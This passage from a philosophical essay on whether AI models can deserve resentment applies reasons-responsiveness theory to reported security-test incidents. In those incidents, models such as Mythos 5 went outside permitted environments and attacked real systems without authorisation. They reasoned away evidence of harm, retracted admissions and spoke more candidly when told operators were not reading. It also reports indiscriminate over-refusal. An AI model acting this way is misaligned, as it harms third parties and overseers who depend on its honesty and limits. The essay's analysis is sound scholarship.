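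Smith and Vickers also consider whether weak AI could change the standard by becoming very common. If such systems made most of the world's moral decisions, their abilities might seem ordinary. They reply that nobody would start blaming three-year-olds for murder if 55% of the world's population were three or younger. This is convincing, but it suggests that the standard depends on which abilities resentment presupposes in its target, not on how common those abilities are. Smith and Vickers include emotion in the standard because the reactive attitudes are partly made of emotion, but it is less obvious why someone must be able to feel resentment to deserve it.

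Tollon reaches a similar verdict by going through the three senses of responsibility. He argues that machines care about nothing, and that any values they seem to have come from the people who designed and deployed them, so they have no character to look down on. They can explain what they did in technical terms but can't justify it, so they have no judgement to criticise. Being held accountable requires weighing other people's interests and seeing things from the point of view of someone you have hurt, and he argues that machines can do neither.

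Tollon's claim about justifications has aged worst. In 2022 he was thinking of systems such as medical diagnostic tools. Language models, when asked why they did something, readily produce a justification in terms of fairness or the user's interests, but their accounts of their own workings are unreliable. A justification made up afterwards is a weak answer, though people often give them too. Tollon's other two claims don't depend on what a machine can put into words, and they are harder to dismiss. He doesn't try to settle whether a machine could ever be conscious, because he thinks it is enough that none is yet.

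Resentment is only one part of holding someone responsible, and Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that other parts can apply to machines, such as sanctioning a system and correcting it so that it behaves better. He has also proposed "technological answerability", a system's capacity to recognise when people want an answer and to give one. Tollon illustrates it with a streaming service that could tell a viewer why it had recommended a show, but adds that companies might use satisfying answers to hide ethical problems in their products.

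Tigard admits this is less than the responsibility we ascribe to people. Some philosophers, such as R. Jay Wallace, think any account of blame based on its consequences leaves out what blame is, since it doesn't fully explain our attitudes and may not separate wrongdoers from everyone else. Sanctions and corrections are also compatible with the objective attitude. A gardener who ties a climbing rose to a trellis corrects it without thinking it has behaved badly. So even if Tigard is right about how much of the practice works on machines, that doesn't make resentment fitting. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of the dispute about responsibility for AI depends on how important the reactive attitudes are. Someone who thinks these attitudes matter little may be content with Tigard's account.

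In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) defends reactive attitudes towards machines that are not conscious. He argues that a functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of love, and therefore of moral concern, without any inner experience. But love is an easier case than resentment. Parents love a newborn baby, who can't understand a demand or answer for anything, and Strawson allowed some kinds of love within the objective attitude. Even if Antill is right about love, defending resentment would still require an argument that the machine can grasp what someone holds against it.

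### Does blame require an agent that can suffer?

Many philosophers think a machine would have to feel something before it could grasp this. Véliz (2021) makes the case at length in *Moral zombies*. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human but without experiences. Véliz's *moral* zombie acts just as human moral agents do. It gives to charity and betrays its friends, but feels neither pleasure nor guilt. She thinks it could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in the limited range of things they do.

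Véliz argues that an agent is morally responsible only if it can act for moral reasons. To do that, it must understand why those reasons matter, for example what it means to hurt someone, and this requires knowing from experience what pain and pleasure are like. Suppose a zombie that has never felt pain is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says it hurts. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. On her view, a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping is likewise following an instruction, since it has no idea what aching arms feel like. When people think about doing harm, they imagine the result and flinch, whereas something that feels nothing can at most have a list of values with a number attached to each.

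The last step is the doubtful one. Véliz allows that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, and that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. People can evidently imagine much that they haven't experienced. A man blind from birth can understand that it would be wrong to deface a painting that other people love to look at, without knowing what seeing is like. He does know what it is like to love something and lose it, so Véliz could say that he has relevant experience to draw on, which a zombie lacks. This defence is plausible, but it makes caring the important thing, and physical pain only one way things come to matter to us.

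Guilt connects suffering with resentment more directly. Someone who resents an injury often wants the offender to feel guilty for what he has done. Guilt is painful, and the pain is part of what distinguishes it from merely believing that one has acted wrongly. So if a model can't suffer, it can't feel the guilt that the person who resents it wants it to feel. Véliz draws a similar conclusion about punishment, arguing that locking a robot in a cell might make a spectacle but would take away nothing the robot values.

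Madva (2019) defends, on Strawson's behalf, the requirement that a responsible agent be capable of felt experience. Neil Levy had argued that responsibility requires only the kind of consciousness that makes information available for reasoning. Madva replies that this begs the question against Strawson's followers, who hold that a responsible agent must be able to have the reactive attitudes and that conscious feeling is part of these attitudes.

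It is still unclear how much of what a resentful person wants depends on the offender's pain. An agent could admit it did wrong, give up something it was pursuing in order to repair the damage, and never repeat the wrong, all without feeling anything. Some victims would feel cheated, but others would think they had received everything they could fairly ask for, and more than most human offenders give. The appeal to guilt is a good objection to wanting a machine to feel sorry, but a weaker one to demanding that it acknowledge a wrong and put it right.

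Véliz also answers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She argues that algorithms only follow proxies for morality. A system programmed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and nobody could list all the exceptions in advance. This is a good argument against hand-written rules, but a language model doesn't rely on such a list and handles the vaccination case easily. Proxies are still a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model may learn to get high scores instead of acting well. Véliz worries more that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and deploy them escape responsibility. That danger is real, but it bears on whether resentment is good policy, and resentment of a machine could be fitting even if it helped the company avoid liability.

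In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) gives one of the most careful replies to the sentience requirement. She argues that none of the four capacities moral agency needs (acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and moral understanding) requires felt experience. Acting intentionally takes beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller may pack her passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either, and neither need the underlying wish to share knowledge. Some moral concepts, such as equality, have no obvious connection with feeling.

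These examples come from people who have plenty of feelings at other times, so they don't show that a creature with no feelings could believe or want anything. Semler's stronger argument is that the main theories of belief define it by what it represents, by patterns of behaviour or by its causes and effects, without reference to feeling. Her case is harder to make for desire. She admits that if we keep asking what someone ultimately wants, we may arrive at a felt sense of fulfilment, though she doubts that the feeling is part of the desire. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and so would expect feeling to be indispensable to desire.

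Many philosophers regard companies as moral agents, although a company feels nothing. Semler doesn't use this as evidence against the sentience requirement. A company has conscious members, and a defender of the requirement can say that the company's agency depends on theirs.

Semler concludes that a moral agent without consciousness is possible, but she doesn't claim that any existing system is one. Even if one existed, it wouldn't follow that people could fittingly resent it in every way they resent each other. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she argues that such an agent would differ from human agents in its moral status and its lack of feeling, and that these differences give us grounds to reserve some decisions for humans. It might be like BP in Shoemaker's account, a proper target for protest but not for anger.

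Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a language model feels anything. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who say it does, and suspects that feeling may require a living body. If today's models feel nothing, resentment that includes wanting the offender to suffer is not a fitting response to them. Protest and demands for correction don't depend on suffering, so whether they are fitting depends instead on whether a model can understand reasons and act on them.

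### Reasoning with a harmful model

Strawson's alternative to resentment is the objective attitude. Taking it towards Mythos 5 would mean asking how often the model is reckless, what causes this, and what would reduce it. Its developers could retrain it, cut off its access to the internet or withdraw it. The security company whose database it entered would have nothing to forgive the model for, though the people who ran the test might have seriously wronged the company.

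This may be hard on victims. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that people make sense of an injury partly by adjusting their resentment as they learn more about whoever caused it, and that AI systems can disrupt this process and so add a second harm to the first. If the burglar were human, the security company would want to know whether he realised the database was real and whether he cared. Researchers can partly answer such questions about a model by running it again, but the victim can't tell from the answers whether to be angry.

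People reason with language models every day, though Strawson also thought the objective attitude ruled this out. He wrote that if we see someone wholly in this way, we may talk and even negotiate with him, but we can't reason with him, or can only pretend to. Yet a programmer might tell a model that its code will fail when a list is empty. The model replies that an earlier line makes this impossible, and she checks and finds that it is right. She can take the argument seriously without thinking that the model could wrong her or owe her anything, because an argument can be good whoever or whatever produced it. In Fenoglio's terms, she does all the judging, and she is accountable if the program fails.

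Perhaps Strawson had in mind people reasoning about how to treat each other, when each must be ready to accept the other's claims. Suppose the programmer tells the model that it had no right to open her private files. If she chose the sentence only because it tends to make the model stop, she is managing the model, and would type nonsense if that worked better. She is treating it as answerable only if she means that it ought to have known better and should now say so.

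Parents often do something in between. Strawson noticed that they can't take a wholly objective attitude towards young children, who are gradually becoming able to hold others responsible and to be responsible themselves. A father explains to his three-year-old why biting is wrong, though she understands little of what he says, because she will come to understand through explanations like this. Scolding a model in a chat window won't teach it in this way, since its weights don't change. A developer who trains a model on explanations of why some conduct is wrong is more like the father, provided that the model learns to recognise the reasons and not just to recite them more fluently.

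## Can a model recognise moral reasons and act on them?

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the best-known account of how sensitive to reasons a responsible agent must be, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide *reasons-responsiveness* into *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. A boy who can recite the reasons against hitting his brother may forget them in a temper, which is a failure of receptivity, or he may see them clearly and hit him anyway, which is a failure of reactivity.

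*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) introduces the underlying idea with a driver who turns right in the ordinary way, unaware that faulty steering would have taken the car right whatever he did. He couldn't have gone left, but he still steered the car. Fischer concludes that people can be responsible without the power to do otherwise. Responsibility requires what he calls guidance control, which depends on how the act actually came about.

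To test for guidance control, we first identify the mechanism that produced the act. Fischer uses the word loosely, to mean roughly the way the act came about, and his standard example is ordinary practical reasoning. We then keep the mechanism the same, imagine that the agent had good reason to do something else, and ask whether the agent would have recognised that reason and acted on it. If a surgeon were secretly controlling a woman's brain, she would do the same thing whatever the reasons were, so she would fail the test. (The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which excludes victims of brainwashing, however sensibly they respond.)

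### How responsive must an agent be?

An agent is *strongly* responsive to reasons if, whenever there was sufficient reason to act differently, it would recognise that reason and act on it. Responsibility does not require this. If it did, a man who knows he should stay at home with his sick daughter but goes to the pub anyway would be exempt because he failed to act on a reason he recognised, even though that failure is what we blame him for.

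An agent is *weakly* responsive to reasons if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. This condition is too weak for responsibility, as Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain with an example in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. Suppose a man pays $50 for a concert ticket. He would have recognised that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. He is sensitive to one reason, but unless he can make sense of this pattern, we should doubt that he is responsible for buying the ticket.

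In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) settle on *moderate* responsiveness, which is much stricter about recognising reasons (receptivity) than about acting on them (reactivity). The agent must recognise reasons regularly, in a pattern that others can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons. Without the moral requirement, a creature that recognised only rewards and penalties could qualify if it did so consistently. This requirement is also why philosophers use psychopaths to test the account. For reactivity, the agent need only act on a reason in one possible situation, and that reason needn't be moral.

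Fischer and Ravizza are lenient about reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. The man in the pub would have stayed at home if someone had offered him £10,000, so he can act on a reason, and he could have done so for his daughter.

In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) discuss Alfred Mele's objection to this, which concerns a man called Fred. Fred is so afraid of going out that he hasn't left his house for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, because he fears fire even more. So he is weakly reactive, and on the account he is responsible for missing the wedding, which seems harsh. Fischer and Ravizza accept that he is responsible but deny that he is blameworthy. They want to distinguish him from someone whose urges are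 irresistible, and suggest that a theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive he needs to go out.

This distinction is reasonable, but it means that passing their test shows less than it seemed to. Judging whether resentment would be fair also requires knowing how strong a reason the agent needs before it will act.

Todd and Tognazzini argue that the test for receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, is incomplete. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His general pattern of recognising reasons is good, so he seems to pass the test, but he couldn't recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you. They propose also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. This requirement matters for language models because their abilities are often patchy.

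### An invented test

The figures in this example are invented. Researchers ask a model to free space on a company's server by deleting old files. They write twenty variants of the task, each with a different sufficient reason to leave one folder alone. In twelve, the reason is moral, for instance that the folder holds the only copy of some patients' medical records. In the other eight, it concerns only cost or convenience. They score separately whether the model recognises the reason and whether it spares the folder because of it.

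| Invented model | Moral reasons recognised (of 12) | Other reasons recognised (of 8) | Recognised reasons acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 6 | 3 of 17 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 9 of 10 |
| D | 12 | 8 | 20 of 20 |

Model D is strongly responsive, at least in these variants. Model B takes account of money but not of patients' interests, so it lacks the moral part of receptivity. Model C acts on nearly every reason it recognises, but if it recognised that deleting the records of 40 patients would be wrong and failed to recognise the same about 400, its pattern would make no more sense than the ticket-buyer's.

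Model A is the difficult case. If the three reasons it missed were all buried in very long files, its pattern of recognition is easy to understand. It also acted on some of the reasons, so it is moderately responsive, even though it deleted the folder in fourteen variants where it recognised a reason not to. Even if it had acted on none of the reasons, Fischer and Ravizza couldn't be certain that it failed their test, because it might have acted on the reason in a twenty-first variant.

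Randomness makes this leniency worse, because over enough runs almost any model will spare almost any folder at least once. A model that never deletes anything would also get a perfect score for sparing folders. The researchers therefore need versions of the task in which deletion is harmless, to check whether the model spares the folder more often when there is a reason to.

Real models sometimes fail this kind of comparison. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a study in which his group asked models to help people get around absurd, unjust or illegitimate rules. The study also included control requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it leaned towards helping. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better. If a model refuses everything, its refusals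 are not a response to the reasons in each case, even if they may look scrupulous.

### Anthropic's resampling experiments

The nearest real equivalents of the invented test are Anthropic's re-runs of the failed security tests with edited evidence.

Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its most harmful plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which its written reasoning allowed that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, whether the researchers added signs of reality, added signs of a simulation or changed nothing. When they restarted it from an earlier point in the transcript, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%. When they asked the model afterwards whether it might be affecting real people or systems, it said it might be in 17% of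 runs with the added signs of reality and 10% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model abandoned the original plan in every run only after the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

Mythos 5 therefore resembles the invented Model A. It often recognised that it might be dealing with a real system and seldom changed course, though it did in at least one situation. It also resembles Fred, except that he needed a stronger reason and Mythos 5 needed only more certainty about a reason it already had. A hunter who thinks there is a fair chance that the rustling in a bush is a child shouldn't wait for certainty before lowering his gun. If he shoots, we call him reckless and don't accept his remaining doubt as an excuse.

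Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already concluded that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited runs, and in about 67% when researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old. The small change is unsurprising because the model already believed the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved reading data without changing anything. A more forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

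This pattern is intelligible and shows reactivity to a lack of authorisation. It is less clear that authorisation functioned as a *moral* reason. An employee may stay out of a private office because of the sign on the door, without any thought for the person who works there. Opus 4.7 questioned its authority in only 1.5% of re-runs, yet when researchers asked who had granted permission, it answered every time that nobody had. We would call this carelessness in a person, and we do blame people for carelessness.

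The internal research model that broke off its attack stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs with the real company's name, and in none when researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. This difference is better evidence of reactivity than the original stop, which could look like luck on its own. However, it shows only a very small degree of reactivity.

### Does biased reasoning count as receptivity?

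Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was dealing with a real system. Separate copies of the model that saw the outputs without the preceding history judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run clearly did so about 1% of the time.

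Suppose a landlord smells gas in a flat he is keen to let and tells himself it must be the drains. He would recognise the smell at once in somebody else's flat, so his bias shows that he failed to use an ability he has, not that he lacks it. If the flat explodes, we will blame him partly for that failure. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5's bias would count against it, since the separate copies show that it had the ability.

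The alternative is that Mythos 5 was more like Tony, able to recognise such reasons in every situation except its own. The timing counts against this. Shortly after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. The rate fell to about 15% within a couple of hundred actions and was near zero when the model carried out the plan. So it seems to have recognised the reason at first and later stopped doing so. Fischer and Ravizza handle such cases with a rule they call tracing. Under this rule, a drunk driver who cannot respond to reasons at the wheel may still be responsible, because he could respond to them when he started drinking.

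Mythos 5's own activity seems to have impaired it much as drink impairs a driver. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% if it had taken one further turn since, and in 40% after three. The model still had the reminder in its context but gave it less weight, unlike a person with a faulty memory who quickly forgets a promise.

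All this assumes that a model's words show what it recognises, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described their question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Researchers also used a tool that translates the network's internal activity into ordinary language. For 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. These translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

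If a model can register a reason without mentioning it, or mention a reason that has no influence on it, receptivity scores based on its words could be too low or too high. Reactivity scores are more reliable because they count actions. They can still be wrong, though, because Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to act *for* the reason it recognised. Someone who leaves a burning shop without stealing anything may have done so only out of fear of the fire, and not because stealing is wrong.

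The research model offers some evidence that written reasoning can affect what a model does. It stopped every time researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Mythos 5's own remarks that its target might be real did not make it stop.

### Moral features or mere wording?

The hacking experiments cover a narrow kind of task. Other researchers have varied the moral features of a much wider range of cases, but they mostly measure what models say they would do. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), an early attempt inspired by *Responsibility and Control*, gave models moral dilemmas and looked at how their judgements changed with new information, for example about a personal relationship.

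A receptive agent should ignore what doesn't matter. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The models often listed more or fewer features than before, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Lazar, who worked on the study, adds that the distractions badly confused a very small model, so the test isn't trivial. The test measures stability, not correctness, since a model that always named the same wrong features would pass. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that the lists are sensible.

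A model's moral verdict can depend on how a case is presented and how the question is asked. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts on a conflict mostly stayed the same after superficial changes to the text, but changed considerably when the story was told from another point of view. The way the researchers asked for a verdict also affected it, and in many cases determined whether the models blamed or excused the narrator. Hearing only one side of a quarrel might sway a fair-minded person, but the format of the question shouldn't.

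A receptive agent should also respond to morally relevant considerations. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which the only way to help someone was to break a moral rule. They averaged over different wordings of the question, so that wording couldn't explain the results. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victim's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The 132 people they surveyed shifted by similar amounts, but responded most to close relationships, while most of the models responded most to consequences.

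Not every such shift is a response to a reason. If the hostages are your own family, that is arguably a new reason to save them, but a description of their screams probably isn't if you already knew they were terrified. A model that changes its answer because of that description may be responding to how the case is written, as people often do.

Another study from Lazar's group closely parallels the concert ticket example. The researchers wrote statements in seven versions, each describing a better outcome than the last, and had models choose between each version and a range of unrelated statements. If a model prefers the third version to some alternative, it should prefer the seventh at least as often. The models put the versions in the right order about 97% of the time. When the versions were compared with unrelated statements, however, even the best models scored only 70% to 80% for consistency,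 while a model that had only been pre-trained scored 10%. Fischer and Ravizza don't demand perfect regularity, so this may meet their standard, but it still leaves many cases in which a model is less likely to choose a version over an alternative when that version describes a better outcome. Lazar doesn't expect choices like these to match what models do in practice.

A model that makes a moral judgement may not act on it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. Twelve models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose at random.

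The models may have been acting on a moral view that most people in the survey don't share, since they also said that it would be unfair to allocate kidneys according to past behaviour. That is a better explanation than the one the result suggests, which is good receptivity and poor reactivity. The models were also more sensitive than people to whether the patient had known the risks, which is a moral feature. However, they were much less willing to call the patient "at fault" for missing out than "responsible" for it, and people made no comparable distinction. Even this may reflect more than sensitivity to wording, because the two terms don't mean quite the same thing.

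Current models are generally good at recognising moral features in short written cases. The evidence that these features reliably guide the models' verdicts is weaker, and the evidence that they reliably guide the models' actions is weaker still.

### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would say that no such experiment could show a model to be responsible. He argues that an agent can be responsible only if it can commit itself to what it does. To do that, it must have *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning that its thoughts are about things for the agent itself and not only for an observer. It must also be able to regard its acts as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken, but it has not made a mistake. A woman who means to keep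 a promise, by contrast, understands what she has committed herself to and can admit it if she fails.

Keshet puts language models on the thermometer's side of this line because, he argues, they only follow statistical patterns in text. Randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act, even though picking words partly at random may look like choosing. Writing out its reasoning first doesn't make the model an author either, since the reasoning comes from the same process. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

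Compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, can agree that randomness doesn't add responsibility. Fischer thinks it shouldn't matter to our responsibility whether the laws of nature fix events with 100% certainty or only 99%. Likewise, whether a model always picks the most probable word or picks at random doesn't affect how responsible it is. Keshet's argument therefore has to rest on his other claim, that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern what models do.

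He accepts that responsibility may depend on responding to reasons and says that models fail even this test. But a description of a brain's firing cells wouldn't mention reasons either, and the person may still respond to them. Fischer and Ravizza look at what the mechanism does when the reasons change. Opus 4.7 didn't change its behaviour in response to a fact it already accepted, but it held back when it learned that it had no permission. That pattern is hard to describe without mentioning permission.

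Keshet could reply that acting *in accordance with* a reason isn't the same as acting *for* it. Fenoglio notes that this distinction is common among sceptics about machine agency. A lift that doesn't move when overloaded acts in accordance with a good reason without acting for it. The reply is fair, and no single experiment can answer it. But the lift responds only to weight. The more kinds of reason a system responds to, and the more sensible the pattern of its responses, the less plausible it is that the system recognises none of them.

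Keshet's description of models is also partly out of date. He writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own sampled attempts. Its behaviour therefore comes from more than imitating text, though this doesn't prove that anything has meaning for the model.

Interpretationists reject intrinsic intentionality. On Daniel Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains and predicts what it does. Keshet answers that such attributions are only a useful way of talking. An interpretationist will say that Keshet has assumed what is in dispute, since there may be nothing more to having a belief, even for people, than being explained and predicted in this way.

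Interpretationism doesn't automatically favour the models, because some attributions predict behaviour badly. Attributing to Opus 4.7 the belief that it has permission predicts its behaviour well, but attributing to Mythos 5 the belief that it is in a simulation does not, since evidence that changed what the model said about its surroundings hardly changed what it did. A more accurate, though much less flattering, prediction is that Mythos 5 will finish the task unless someone tells it flatly that the system is real.

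*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a test for whether a system is committed to a norm. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that someone committed to a norm must be ready to criticise himself when he breaks it and to try to do better. He argues that we can detect commitment by changing a system's internal limits, such as how much it can remember, and seeing whether it finds a new way to follow the norm as well as those limits allow. Similarly, a man who cares about being on time will leave earlier after he breaks his leg. Conforming to a norm isn't enough to show commitment, because a system might conform only as long as nothing changes.

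Nobody has yet run this test on the models in Anthropic's incidents. But if commitment can be tested this way, Keshet can't rule it out just by describing how models generate text. He would have to show that they fail the test. Mythos 5 soon disregarded a reminder about scope, which suggests that some of them would fail.

### What is a model's mechanism?

We can't apply Fischer and Ravizza's test until we have identified the mechanism that produced the action, and Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone knows how to do this for an AI system. Fischer relies on our intuitions about clear cases, such as the intuition that ordinary deliberation is a different mechanism from stimulation by a surgeon's electrodes. We have few such intuitions about language models.

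Whether Mythos 5 counts as receptive to reasons can depend on what we count as its mechanism. If the mechanism is its weights, then the separate copies that recognised 79% of the evidence used the same mechanism, and it was highly receptive. If the mechanism also includes everything the model had written during the incident, the copies used a different one and their success is irrelevant. Lazar also raises the possibility that a model's single answers vary while the average of many is stable, in which case it isn't obvious which is the model's own answer. A company could build a system that always acted on the majority of a hundred samples, and this system might respond to reasons better than any single sample does.

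When the landlord talks himself into believing that the smell is only the drains, we treat this as one of the ways he reasons, not as a new mechanism taking over, and we hold it against him. It seems natural to treat a model's own earlier writing as part of its reasoning too. A sentence that researchers insert into that reasoning is more like the surgeon's electrodes, so the research model's perfect record of stopping after such an insertion is weak evidence of how receptive it is to reasons. A fairer test is to change the evidence and leave the model to interpret it.

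By that standard, Mythos 5 could recognise that its target might be real, and it could stop. It is still uncertain whether it was receptive to moral reasons, because the experiments varied whether the target was real, permission and scope, but not who would be hurt or how badly. A model that responded only to the rules of the exercise might have produced the same results.

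## What does the debate over psychopaths show?

Some people also seem to know the rules without grasping the moral reasons behind them. In the philosophical literature, a psychopath is someone of normal intelligence who is in touch with reality and knows that the law forbids murder, but feels no sympathy for his victims and no guilt about harming them. Philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible for his crimes. If he isn't, it is hard to see how a language model that recites moral rules but has no moral feelings could be responsible for the harm it does. If he is, lacking moral feelings isn't enough to exempt the model.

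Both sides rely on claims about what psychopaths understand, and some of these claims have held up badly.

### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor interviews the person, reads his prison or hospital files, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 traits. North American researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores at least 30 out of 40. But Sinnott-Armstrong explains in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopathy is a matter of degree, and that psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population but a much larger share of prisoners.

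Most of the traits belong to one of two groups, or factors. Factor 1 is social and emotional detachment, which includes superficial charm, lying, manipulativeness, shallow emotions and a lack of empathy and remorse. Factor 2 is antisocial behaviour, which includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility and trouble with the law from an early age. *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) compares AI with people who score very high on Factor 1 and only slightly high on Factor 2. These people can plan, they lead fairly normal lives, and some do well in finance. However, the best-known experiments tested prisoners, so the evidence is mostly about a different group from the one compared with AI.

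Some of the 20 items record past misconduct, such as breaking the terms of parole. A high score therefore partly reflects past misconduct, so it can't fully explain why someone behaved badly. The philosophical arguments mostly concern the emotional traits in Factor 1.

### What do psychopaths understand about right and wrong?

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children about moral violations, such as hitting another child, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school. He asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at a different school, and why it was wrong. By the age of four, most children say that wearing pyjamas would be fine with the teacher's permission but that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how philosophers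 came to treat this task as a test of moral understanding.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten imprisoned psychopaths and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other prisoners answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of behaviour.

As Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, the prisoners tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. People often summarise the result, as Nerantzi does, by saying that psychopaths regard every rule as a mere convention, but these answers suggest the opposite. Blair suspected that the prisoners were trying to seem reformed in the hope of early release, and that they really saw all the rules as conventions. Some of their explanations fit his reading, since a few said that hitting a child was wrong because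 it wasn't socially acceptable. Critics replied that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths see all rules as moral. Because the result fits both readings and comes from only ten people, it is poor evidence for either.

The task itself is also open to question. Blair's version relied partly on how serious people thought each act was. Shoemaker objects that moral wrongs needn't be more serious than breaches of convention, and he cites a study in which children stopped distinguishing the two kinds once the examples were equally serious. Levy gives the example of pinching someone, which is a moral wrong but surely less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour.

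In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. This kept prisoners from trying to make a good impression by calling every act wrong. Those with high psychopathy scores sorted the list about as well as the others. The researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

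Levy isn't persuaded, because Blair had asked for the prisoners' own opinions, while under the new instructions they were in effect predicting what most people would say. An anthropologist can learn which acts a village condemns without condemning them herself. Knowing how many acts of each kind were on the list also helped the prisoners. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their results, and those who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did worse. These are fair objections, but they also weaken the case that psychopaths lack moral knowledge. If a psychopath may give right answers only because he knows how people talk, he may also give wrong ones because he thinks a parole board wants to hear them.

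Larger collections of evidence suggest that the differences are small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas about whether to harm one person to save several. Others asked people to rank the considerations that matter in a hard case, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the ranking tests, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the dilemmas and about 1% in the ranking tests.

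Even the larger figure is hard to interpret as a sign of a moral defect. In the dilemmas, the "unusual" answer was to sacrifice one person for the sake of several, which many moral philosophers would recommend. The results of individual studies also conflict. One from 1977 found that psychopaths reasoned about morality at a higher level than other people.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2013 review of six kinds of test by Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly concluded that any abnormality in psychopaths' moral judgements is much subtler than their behaviour would suggest.

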